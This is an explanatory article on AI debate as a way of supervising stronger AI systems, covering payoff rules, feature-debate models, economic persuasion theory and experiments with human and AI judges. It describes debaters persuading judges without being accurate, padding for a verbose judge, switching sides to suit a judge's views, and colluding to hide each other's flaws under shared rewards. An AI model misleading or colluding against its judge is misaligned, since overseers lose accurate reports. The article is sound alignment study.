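# AI debate without a zero-sum payoff: what debaters are rewarded for besides the truth

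## What is an AI debate, and what makes it zero-sum?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question. A judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who wins, and each debater's reward in training depends on that verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and made the contest zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. They expected this to give each debater a reason to expose the other's errors.

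Some researchers also use "debate" to mean having several models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats this as a separate family of methods because no judge hears the arguments and rules on them.

### The judge's difficulty

Developers train many AI systems on human feedback. A person rates the system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Irving and colleagues described the limits of this method. A person can label photographs, so a system can learn that task by imitation. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip by hand, but most people can recognise a good backflip, so a system can learn that task from ratings. On harder tasks ratings fail too, because an answer can contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, even with an explanation. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018),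 a plain-language companion to their paper, gave as examples an agent working in a computer-security environment and an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes the same point about autonomous AI agents, whose full output even an expert would find very difficult to judge directly.

Training on the verdicts of an overstretched judge can also teach AI systems to persuade the judge instead of answering correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making their answers more accurate.

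A second AI system can look for flaws that the judge misses, but its criticisms may also be flawed, and so may the replies to them. In a debate, the systems can keep replying to each other until they reach a point that the judge can settle without help. OpenAI compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

### The game of 2018

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
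2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater receives a reward that depends only on winning or losing, so that it does best by making its own victory as probable as possible.

The judge needs instructions for step 4. Irving and colleagues suggested writing them in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

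In their running example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so at this point the judge would probably side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

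This exchange leaves out a lot, including any comparison of the beaches or the average temperatures. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argued that a single path is still informative if strong opponents chose it, just as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game. The rules have to be strict for this to work. A debater who abandons a line of argument loses (if Alice switches to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, Bob should win), and so does a debater whose opponent exposes a single flaw, however many other points that debater made.

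Neither debater has to lie, since both may pick the true answer and compete over who supports it better. Many experiments instead assign one debater a false answer to test whether the honest side wins. The debate is mainly a source of reward for training. Once training is over, a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the rest.

Later versions change the roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution, with a weaker language model as judge.

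### Lying and refuting lies

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, they wrote, one can hope that both debaters will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They stated explicitly that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Whether the claim is true depends on the judge and the arguments, and no payoff rule can make it true. If a judge always prefers the longer text, the game is still zero-sum, but the best strategy is to write a lot. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw something similar in preliminary runs without a word limit. The critic's texts grew substantially, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards verbosity. The result also depends on the question. In *Rational Alignments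 of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) found that, in a formal model with two debaters, truth prevails when the true answer is the easier one to support and fails when it is the harder.

In the first experiment to support debate, Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. They then had two debaters who could see the whole image take turns choosing pixels, three each. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. For each image, the experimenters scored the liar on the best of the nine possible false digits. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% with random pixels to 85.2% with debate.

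In a variant of the same experiment, the liar did not have to name its digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Both versions were zero-sum; the difference was that the liar could now adapt its lie as the game went on. Neither debater could falsify a pixel, but debaters who write prose can make false statements, so the digit result carries over to ordinary argument only in part.

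In debates conducted in words, who judges seems to make a large difference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, with the judges' beliefs recorded before the debate began. Human judges corrected themselves, while the effects on weaker language models ranged from significant improvements to declines in accuracy. This complicates designs that rely on an AI judge, and it is a reason to treat the central claim as a separate claim for each kind of judge and question. Some arguments, known as obfuscated arguments, also contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, so an honest opponent cannot point it out.

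### Three kinds of payoff

The payoff rule turns the outcome of a debate into a reward for each debater. A debate is zero-sum if the two rewards add up to zero in every possible outcome.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bob wins | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The judge can also give a graded score, such as any number *a* between −1 and 1 for Alice and −*a* for Bob. Irving and colleagues raised this option because a debater who expects to lose an all-or-nothing contest has a reason to gamble, for example by misleading the judge.

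A game is constant-sum if the rewards always add up to the same total, whatever that total is. Suppose that the winner gets 1, the loser gets nothing, and a draw is worth half each:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Bob wins | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Subtract one half from every reward and the game becomes zero-sum. The subtraction is the same in every outcome, so it cannot turn a worse strategy into a better one, and the incentives stay as they were. For this reason Runestone Academy's *Introduction to Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, a textbook chapter, uses "zero-sum" for both. Strictly speaking the 2018 game belongs here, since the debaters' probabilities of winning add up to one. So does the reward of Kenton and colleagues, who asked their judge for eight votes and paid each player its share of them: if six votes go to one player, the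 rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. (Their penalties for overlong or malformed output fall on one player alone, so the total is constant only while both keep to the format.)

More generally, a two-player game is zero-sum, up to rescaling and shifting the payoffs, whenever the players' interests are completely opposed, including their preferences over gambles. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved this in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*.

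The opposition breaks down as soon as the total can vary. Add one row to the last table, for a judge who is too confused to reach any verdict and gives both debaters the loser's reward:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Bob wins | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge confused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This game is non-zero-sum because both debaters prefer a draw to a confused judge. They could serve this common interest by arguing more clearly or by settling on a false story that is easy to follow, and the payoff rule would reward both equally.

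### What players do with a payoff

Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. In Runestone Academy's example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. If the cutter divides it into 40% and 60%, the chooser takes the larger piece and the cutter gets 40%. An even cut gives the cutter 50%. Cutting evenly and taking the larger piece on offer is therefore an equilibrium, because the cutter would lose by switching and the chooser would gain nothing. The division is fair even if neither person cares about fairness. The 2018 proposal is meant to get truth from debaters in the same way.

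*Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) shows that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game. This makes it reasonable to speak of "optimal play" without specifying an equilibrium. But two equilibria with the same payoffs might produce different debate transcripts and leave the judge knowing quite different things.

Knowing that an equilibrium exists does not produce a model that plays it. The usual way to look for one is self-play, in which a model trains by playing both sides of the game. Self-play keeps the debaters evenly matched as they improve, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies its opponent can't refute. Self-play had already worked for Go and chess when Irving and colleagues wrote, but they knew of no theory that explained why it should reliably settle on optimal play. They described one way it might fail. Both sides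 could learn to be honest and then, from lack of practice, lose the skill of catching lies, so that one side could start lying again and win for a while.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, contrasts it with a terminal goal, which is an end in itself. If a debater's terminal goal is to win, then accuracy, brevity, the judge's trust and the opponent's confusion are all possible instrumental goals, each worth pursuing as long as it helps the debater win. Honesty is then an instrumental goal too, and the debate design works to the extent that honesty remains the best available way to win.

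### The rule, the best play and the trained model

Discussions of debate often don't distinguish between the payoff rule, the behaviour the rule makes optimal, and the aims a model actually acquires.

The designer writes the payoff rule, which gives 1 to the debater the judge prefers and 0 to the other. The rule doesn't refer to truth, because a designer who could compute the truth would not need a debate. Optimal play depends on the rule, the judge's habits and the statements available to the debaters, so the same rule can favour honesty with one judge and padding with another. The digit experiment tested only the payoff rule and optimal play. Its debaters were untrained search procedures that looked ahead through possible moves, so there was no question about what they were aiming at.

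A correct reward does not settle what a trained model aims at. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the expert was replaced by a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before while its reward became more and more negative. The reward was correct throughout, but following the bot had fitted it equally well during training. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model based only on its behaviour, without assuming that it represents the goal internally or desires anything, and a debater's "aims" can be read the same way.

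*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". Outer alignment is the match between what the designer intends and the objective they specify. Inner alignment is the match between that specified objective and the one the trained model pursues. Rewarding debaters for winning verdicts when the designer wants the truth is an outer alignment problem. If training produces a debater with some aim other than winning, that is an inner alignment problem, and it may be hard to notice because a model can get a lot of reward without aiming at it. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. We cannot tell from a debater's record of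 wins whether it is a reward optimizer.

A debater that has argued honestly in every training debate may be aiming at the truth or at the judge's approval, and the transcripts could be identical. The difference would matter most in use, if the user takes the first answer without running a debate, because no opponent would be there to object. Even in a debate, several correct arguments may be good enough to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can choose among them to serve a latent objective, an aim that the payoff rule does not measure.

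## What does a zero-sum payoff guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In a zero-sum debate, any outcome that is better for one debater is worse for the other, so within a single debate Bob has nothing to offer Alice in return for her silence about his mistakes. If pointing out a flaw in his argument would raise her chance of winning, she gains by doing so.

A zero-sum payoff rewards Alice for pointing out a flaw only if she notices it, has a turn left to explain it, and moves the judge towards her by doing so. It also gives neither debater a reason to correct an error that doesn't affect who wins. If Alice and Bob both have the price of a flight wrong by the same amount, the traveller may never find out.

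A zero-sum payoff also guarantees that a player's score is the same in every equilibrium. If the rules are the same for both sides, so that either debater may give any answer and a coin toss decides who speaks first, the equilibrium score is even. Two debaters who tell the same lie therefore get the same score as two who tell the truth.

### Debate games

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a zero-sum game between two fully informed players to study when optimal debaters tell the truth. The model follows the steps of the 2018 game and fills in some details. The state of the world is random, and both debaters see it. They choose their answers at the same time. After the arguments, the judge makes one check on the world, called an "experiment", and the debaters receive rewards between −1 and 1. The answer of the debater with the higher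 reward becomes the outcome, and a coin toss settles ties.

The *debate error* is the distance between that outcome and the true answer. A debate is *truth-promoting* if the error is zero in every possible world, whichever optimal strategies the debaters use. If the error can be positive but never exceeds some amount ε, the debate is ε-truth-promoting.

Once both debaters have given their answers, the rest of the game has a fixed value for each side. Optimal debaters can therefore work backwards and choose the answer that will do best in the argument that follows. They choose the true answer only if it does best.

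Kovařík and Carey then simplified the model to what they call a feature debate. The world is a list of facts, or features, and each argument reveals one of them. Debaters can't lie about a feature, on the reasoning that the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. After each side has revealed *N* features, the judge forms a belief *b* about the answer, which is a number between 0 and 1. If Alice answered *x* and Bob answered *y*, the rewards are:

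Alice: |*b* − *y*| − |*b* − *x*|

Bob: |*b* − *x*| − |*b* − *y*|

Each debater loses by being far from the judge's belief and gains when the opponent is far from it. The true answer does not appear in either formula, so it can affect the rewards only through *b*.

### A debate that truth wins and one that it loses

Suppose the question is whether a machine will run, and it runs only if all its essential parts work. At first, the judge thinks each part has an even chance of working. One debater answers yes (1), the other answers no (0), and each may reveal two facts.

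| Machine | True answer | Judge's final belief that it runs | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two essential parts, both working | Yes | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Four essential parts, all working | Yes | ¼ | −½ | ½ |
| Four essential parts, one broken | No | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If the machine has two parts, the "yes" debater can show that both work, so the judge knows the machine runs. If it has four, the debater can show only that two of them work, and the "no" debater uses its turns to describe the colour of the paint. The judge still doesn't know whether the other two parts work, so it puts the chance that the machine runs at ½ × ½ = ¼, and the false answer wins. If the debaters could answer with any number, both would do best to say ¼, which is wrong by ¾ because the machine does run.

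Every row has the same payoff rule, but the rows differ in how many facts, or features, the true answer depends on compared with how many one debater can reveal alone. Kovařík and Carey proved that a feature debate is truth-promoting whenever the question depends on at most *N* features, where *N* is the number each debater can reveal. With one more feature, the error can reach its maximum in the worst case, and for some questions it averages ½.

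The last row shows that some lies are harder to refute than others. In that row, the lie is that the machine runs, and a single broken part refutes it, however many parts the machine has. That lie is easier to refute than to defend, as Irving and colleagues hoped. When all four parts work, the lie is that something is broken, and refuting it takes more turns than the honest debater has.

Debate fails differently when the question is whether the number of working parts is odd. Every part still unknown could flip the answer, so a judge who gives each part a ½ chance of working stays at exactly ½ until the last part is revealed. If the debate is too short to reveal every part, the only optimal answer is ½, which is never correct. A judge who expects nearly every part to be broken switches from one confident answer to the opposite one each time a working part is revealed, and whoever speaks last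 wins.

A debater can also stall by pointing out an apparent fault that some other fact would explain away, so that the honest debater has to spend a turn explaining it. If each accusation takes one turn to make and several to answer, the honest debater runs out of turns.

Kovařík and Carey proposed a practical test based on the advantage of speaking last. If reversing the order of the speakers changes the rewards by a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. The test detects the erratic judge but misses the four-part machine, where the false answer wins in either order. Real debates between language models show order effects. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) paired four models against one another and let the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying. The judge, a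 weaker model, significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings.

Debate works better on questions that people settle by weighing pros and cons. If every fact is independent evidence, each one raises or lowers the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the chance in favour divided by the chance against) by a fixed amount. Both debaters reveal their strongest facts, the order doesn't matter, and there is a single optimal answer. Any remaining error comes from the facts they had no time for, so it is zero if those facts balance across the two sides, but often they won't. Suppose that the judge starts at even odds, ten facts each add 1 and one fact subtracts 3. All the facts add up to 7, or a probability of about 99.9% (using natural logarithms). With one turn each, the judge hears +1 and −3 and ends up at about 12%. A true answer supported by many small pieces of evidence can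 therefore lose a short debate to a false answer supported by one strong piece.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the judge in a feature debate treats every revealed fact as if it had come up by chance. A judge who considered why a debater chose to reveal a fact could get the four-part machine right. The "no" debater knew the state of every part and would have won at once by naming a broken one, but it talked about the paint instead, so the judge could infer that probably no part was broken.

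### What economists know about competing experts

Economists have studied this kind of suspicion for decades using models in which informed parties try to influence a decision-maker. The results depend heavily on whether anyone can check what the parties say.

*Cheap talk* is communication that nobody can verify and that doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a single informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only a range in which the truth lies. In a simple case, the truth is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to match it, and the sender wants a decision that is 0.1 higher. An exact report would not be credible, since the sender would inflate it. The sender can credibly use at most two messages,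 "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like a decision of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport.

If the sender wants a decision at least 0.25 higher than the receiver does, the only range left contains every possibility. In this *babbling equilibrium*, the message has nothing to do with what the sender knows, the receiver ignores it, and neither would gain by changing strategy alone. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, if the two coordinate on the equilibrium with the most ranges, the receiver does better as their preferences become more alike.

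Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. If sender and receiver rank the possible decisions the same way whatever the truth is, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If the game between them is zero-sum, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as babbling, where the sender's messages carry no information.

A debate is different because the debaters oppose each other, and neither has to oppose the judge. But this opposition can't make cheap talk informative. Suppose Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", they care only about winning, and the judge can't check anything. They can make the same statements whatever the truth is, and the same statements lead to the same verdict. They are therefore playing the same zero-sum game, with the same value, whether "yes" is right or wrong, so Alice wins equally often in both cases. The verdict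 can depend on the truth only if the truth affects what debaters can say or what happens to them when they say it.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. This is much closer to a feature debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition in such a setting brings out everything relevant. Their answer depends on the decision-maker:

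- A strategically sophisticated decision-maker, who knows which variables matter and what the parties want, may not need competition. Such a person can treat silence as bad news, as the suspicious judge did with the machine.
- If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough.
- Competition can make up for these weaknesses if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

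In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement, full revelation requires that, in each possible state of the world, some party wants that state known. A debate with one side assigned to each answer meets this condition, because whichever answer is true, one debater wants the judge to know it. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a zero-sum payoff. But it assumes that the debater who wants the truth known can prove it, and with four parts and two turns, the "yes" debater cannot.

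*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) assumes that nobody knows the truth at the outset. Each sender chooses what information to produce, like a company that commissions a test and has to publish the result. In general, competition has an ambiguous effect on how much is revealed. It reveals at least as much as collusion, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender can act alone to add to what the others reveal and reach any feasible outcome that is more informative. A strict turn limit can break this condition, because a debater with two turns cannot supply four missing facts.

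An outcome can be no worse than collusion and still fall short of full revelation. Full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome if senders can produce any information they like, two of them have completely opposed preferences, and their payoffs are suitably nonlinear in the receiver's belief. The last condition matters because, if the payoffs are linear, the good news and bad news from a test cancel out on average. Neither sender then has a reason to run the test, so leaving the receiver ignorant is also an equilibrium.

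*Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) found that, in a laboratory, two people competing as senders revealed more in total than a single sender did. Receivers earned more as a result, but the competing senders still did not reveal full information.

### What the judge already believes

In all these models, the decision-maker at least interprets proven facts correctly. Human and AI judges also have their own beliefs, and a zero-sum payoff can reward debaters for repeating them.

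In a feature debate, the optimal answers are exactly those within the range of beliefs the judge could hold after the best play by both sides. If one debater can reveal everything relevant, that range shrinks to the truth, and a mistaken starting belief does no harm so long as it leaves the truth possible. Otherwise the starting belief carries through to the verdict. Suppose a bridge is safe, but no evidence the debaters can present will move the judge from a 20% belief that it is. Alice answers 20%, and Bob honestly answers 100%. Alice receives |0.2 − 1| − |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.8, and Bob receives −0.8. Bob can avoid the loss by answering 20% as well. Both then receive zero, and neither challenges the judge's belief, although both know it is wrong.

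Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as someone with a mistaken prior belief. They also mention tactics this model leaves out, including bribes and threats. The debater doesn't have to be able to carry these out, as long as the judge believes it can. Zero-sum rewards don't rule out such tactics, because they set the debaters against each other and the judge is not a player.

Carro and colleagues tested whether language models shape their positions to suit the judge, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 questions, repeated and rephrased each question, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. Then they asked each model to choose which side to defend before a judge whose description suggested disagreement with the model's own view. One such judge was a vindictive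 person inclined towards vigilante justice.

The models often switched to the side that suited the judge. When the researchers gave no description of the judge, the models rarely switched, though they still had instructions to win. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001) both in debate and in *consultancy*, where a single model argues its case and the judge asks questions. The prospect of an opponent had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Carro and colleagues did not train the models on verdicts, so the experiment shows what models do when asked to persuade a particular judge, but not how strong the habit would become under training.

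The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and did not play the character described. All four models were more persuasive to this judge when they defended their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another plausible explanation is that the judge already shared many of those views. When the debaters argued simultaneously, the judge made 24 decisions on each question, with different models defending each side, and on average 84.5% of these decisions favoured the same side. The judge's initial views seem to have mattered more than who was arguing or how well. A different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told which model wrote them, and rated those that went *against* the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

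Since those questions had no agreed answers, the experiment could not measure whether debate corrects a mistaken judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured this using pairs of true and false statements about 100 subtopics, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Across all conditions, 507 people took part. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that no one had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

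Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it had addressed, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). 20.7% switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4.3% switched the other way. Judges in consultancy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but they became much more confident.

If these verdicts had set the debaters' payoffs, the side with the true statement would have won 57.6% of the time overall, 70.2% with judges who began with the correct general belief, and 44.4% with judges who began with the false one. Debate had more than doubled the last group's accuracy from 20%, but a debater who could recognise such judges would still have done slightly better to defend the false statement. There were only 45 such judges, so the shortfall from 50% may be luck.

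AI judges gave the true side anything from a large advantage to almost no chance:

| Judge | Starting belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None added | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None added | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | None added | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False belief added | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False belief added | 13.1% | 8.1% |
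| GPT-5.2 | False belief added | 16.7% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.2's improvement without an added belief was statistically significant (p = .044), as was Gemma-3-4B's decline, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not (p = .068). In the bottom half of the table, the researchers had told the judges to reason from a false belief and revise it only for sufficiently strong reasons, so the judges may have been stubborn partly because they were following instructions. Still, a debater that defended the truth before the last of these judges would have lost about 94% of the time, and a zero-sum payoff would have trained it to stop defending the truth. The debaters in this experiment had assigned positions and did not know what their judges believed, so they could not exploit those beliefs.

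Using several judges helped when the judges were people. The researchers grouped human verdicts in threes and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, and the groups improved from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of copies of one AI model were less reliable. When three copies discussed a debate, the only judge who had started with the correct general belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while the only judge who had started with the false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time.

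## What changes when debaters can gain or lose together?

A designer might want to penalise both debaters when a debate leaves the judge confused, and reward both when both give good answers. In 2020 Vojtěch Kovařík argued that such rules would probably make human discussions more productive but would very likely break AI debate. Under these rules, a debater can gain by keeping quiet about its opponent's mistakes.

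Kovařík and Carey had raised the problem briefly in their paper, with the same two rules as examples. They described the incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me." This is a form of collusion, meaning behaviour that raises the debaters' joint reward but leaves the judge less informed. The debaters can collude without communicating or agreeing on anything beforehand.

### What the second debater is for

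Kovařík starts with a single AI system that maximises whatever reward its user connects it to. The user asks a question and gives the system a reward of 1 for an answer the user likes and 0 for any other. Kovařík sets aside the risk that the system tampers with its reward or escapes its controls. He also assumes that it cares only about the reward for its answer, though some of his readers doubted that he could assume this.

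Even then, the user may struggle to grade a single answer. If the system recommends pancakes for dinner, the user may think pancakes are fine but like some other foods better, and have no obvious standard for whether a fine answer deserves the reward. Kovařík proposes running two copies of the system and rewarding whichever gives the better answer, since he finds comparing two answers much easier than grading one.

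If the copies can attack each other's answers, the setup becomes a debate. Each copy then has a reason to avoid flaws that the user would miss alone, because another copy could point them out. That reason disappears when the payoff rule leaves a copy worse off for pointing out a flaw.

### A flaw that costs too much to mention

In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's answer, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would increase the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater speaks up if a confused judge means a draw, but is better off saying nothing if confusion means that both sides lose.

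To put this into numbers, suppose that Bob recommends an island near Bali and Alice knows that the last ferry of the season leaves before the traveller lands. She can only prove it by going through several contradictory timetables. Let *b* be her chance of winning if she stays silent, *g* the amount by which the flaw raises that chance if the judge follows her explanation, and *c* the probability that she confuses the judge. A win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a confused judge leaves her with *v*. Exposing the flaw pays if

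(1 − *c*)(*b* + *g*) + *cv* > *b*

With *b* = 0.50, *g* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10, the expected rewards are:

| Alice's choice | A confused judge means | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | Either rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Exposes the flaw | A draw (*v* = 0.5) | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| Exposes the flaw | Both lose (*v* = 0) | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.9 |

When confusion counts as a draw, Bob loses whatever Alice gains by speaking. But if confusion counts as a loss for both debaters, both do better if Alice stays silent, even though the traveller then misses the ferry.

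This is an interpretation of Kovařík's two figures, because he gives no starting chance and no formula. The 5% could also be the overall effect, with the risk of confusion already counted. Alice would then win 55% of the time, confuse the judge 10% of the time and lose the remaining 35%. Exposing the flaw would earn her 0.55 on average even if she got nothing when the judge was confused, so she would speak up. Kovařík's conclusion would follow only if the joint penalty were much worse than an ordinary defeat (below −0.5 on this scale).

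Solving the inequality for *v* shows that Alice speaks if *v* > *b* + *g* − *g*/*c*, which here is 0.05, so only a harsh rule would keep her silent. Even if confusing the judge made both debaters lose (*v* = 0), she would have exposed the flaw if it were worth 5.6 percentage points instead of 5. The flaw must be worth more when the debater is ahead. With *v* = 0, a debater with an 80% chance of winning needs a flaw worth 8.9 points before she will risk confusing the judge, while one with a 20% chance needs only 2.2 points. This limits the damage a little, because the leading debater is hiding flaws in an answer that the judge will probably reject anyway.

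Scoring the debate as a draw when the judge is confused does not reveal every flaw either. At 80%, Alice would still keep quiet about a flaw worth less than 3.3 points, because she would be giving up a likely win for a draw. But the debaters' total payoff is constant under that rule, so Bob would gain if she spoke, and the two have no common interest in her silence.

The joint penalty partly achieves its designer's aim. If Alice could halve the risk of confusion by explaining the timetables more clearly, she would gain 0.0275 when confusion makes both debaters lose, but only 0.0025 when it counts as a draw. Under the joint penalty, her expected reward would rise to 0.5225 and she would expose the flaw after all. The penalty therefore encourages clear criticism where it is possible, but suppresses criticism of flaws that nobody can explain simply, which is where the judge most needs a second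 AI.

Letting debaters gain or lose together also changes what the judge can conclude when nobody objects. Suppose half of Bob's answers contain a serious flaw, and Alice normally exposes nine out of ten of these. If she raises no objection, the chance that the answer is flawed falls from 50% to about 9%. But if she is silent because of the payoff rule, the chance stays at 50%, and a judge who doesn't realise this will trust the answer far too much.

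### How much shared reward is too much

The example is a special case of a reward with two parts, one that the debaters compete for and one that they share. Write Alice's reward as

*W* + *λS*

where *W* is her chance of winning (counting a draw as half a win), *S* is something that pays both debaters equally, and *λ* is the weight the designer gives it. Suppose that exposing a flaw raises *W* by Δ and lowers *S* by *L*. Alice gains Δ and loses *λL*, so she stays silent if

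*λ* > Δ / *L*

For the ferry, let *S* be the probability that the judge is not confused. Exposing the flaw raises Alice's share of the contest by Δ = 0.045 and lowers *S* by *L* = 0.10, so the critical weight is Δ/*L* = 0.45. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, each gets half a point less than in a draw. This is a weight of 0.5, just enough to keep Alice from exposing the flaw.

Under the other well-meant rule, both debaters get a bonus if the judge thinks both answers are good. Suppose that this time Alice has found a flaw that is easy to explain. Exposing it would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 90%, but lower the probability that the judge approves of both answers from 80% to 10%. The critical weight is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, so if the bonus is worth 0.6 of a win, she does better by hiding the flaw.

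Whether the shared part of the reward discourages criticism depends on what *S* measures. If *S* is the judge's approval, exposing a flaw lowers it, even though the judge now knows more. If *S* measured the truth instead, exposing a flaw would raise it, *L* would be negative, and both parts of the reward would favour criticism. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) defines a similar cooperative debate, in which each message earns a reward equal to the information it adds about the correct answer. A designer can only give such a reward on questions whose answers are known. On other questions, the designer has to rely on the judge's opinion, in which the debaters have a common interest.

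Weights below the critical value also cause problems. The contest parts of the two rewards always add up to 1, so the total reward is 1 + 2*λS*, and exposing a flaw lowers it by 2*λL* however small *λ* is. In a single debate with a small bonus, Alice will still expose Bob's flaw, because her own gain is larger than her share of the loss. But if she and Bob will debate again, the higher total reward gives her a reason to consider leaving the flaw unexposed.

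### Silence over many debates

Suppose that Alice and Bob debate again and again, that both of their answers always contain a flaw, and that each can see the other's. If one exposes a flaw and the other doesn't, the one who spoke wins 90% of the time. Otherwise their chances are even. Each also gets a bonus of 0.3 if the judge hears of no flaws, 0.1 if the judge hears of one, and nothing if the judge hears of both. The rewards in each debate, with Alice's first, are:

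| | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 1.0 |
| **Alice exposes** | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In a single debate, each debater does better by exposing the other's flaw, whatever the other does. Exposing it earns 1.0 instead of 0.8 if the other stays silent, and 0.5 instead of 0.2 if the other exposes a flaw too. Both therefore end up with 0.5, when they could have had 0.8 each by staying silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest get less than they could have had together. Unusually, the designer wants this outcome, because the judge hears about both flaws.

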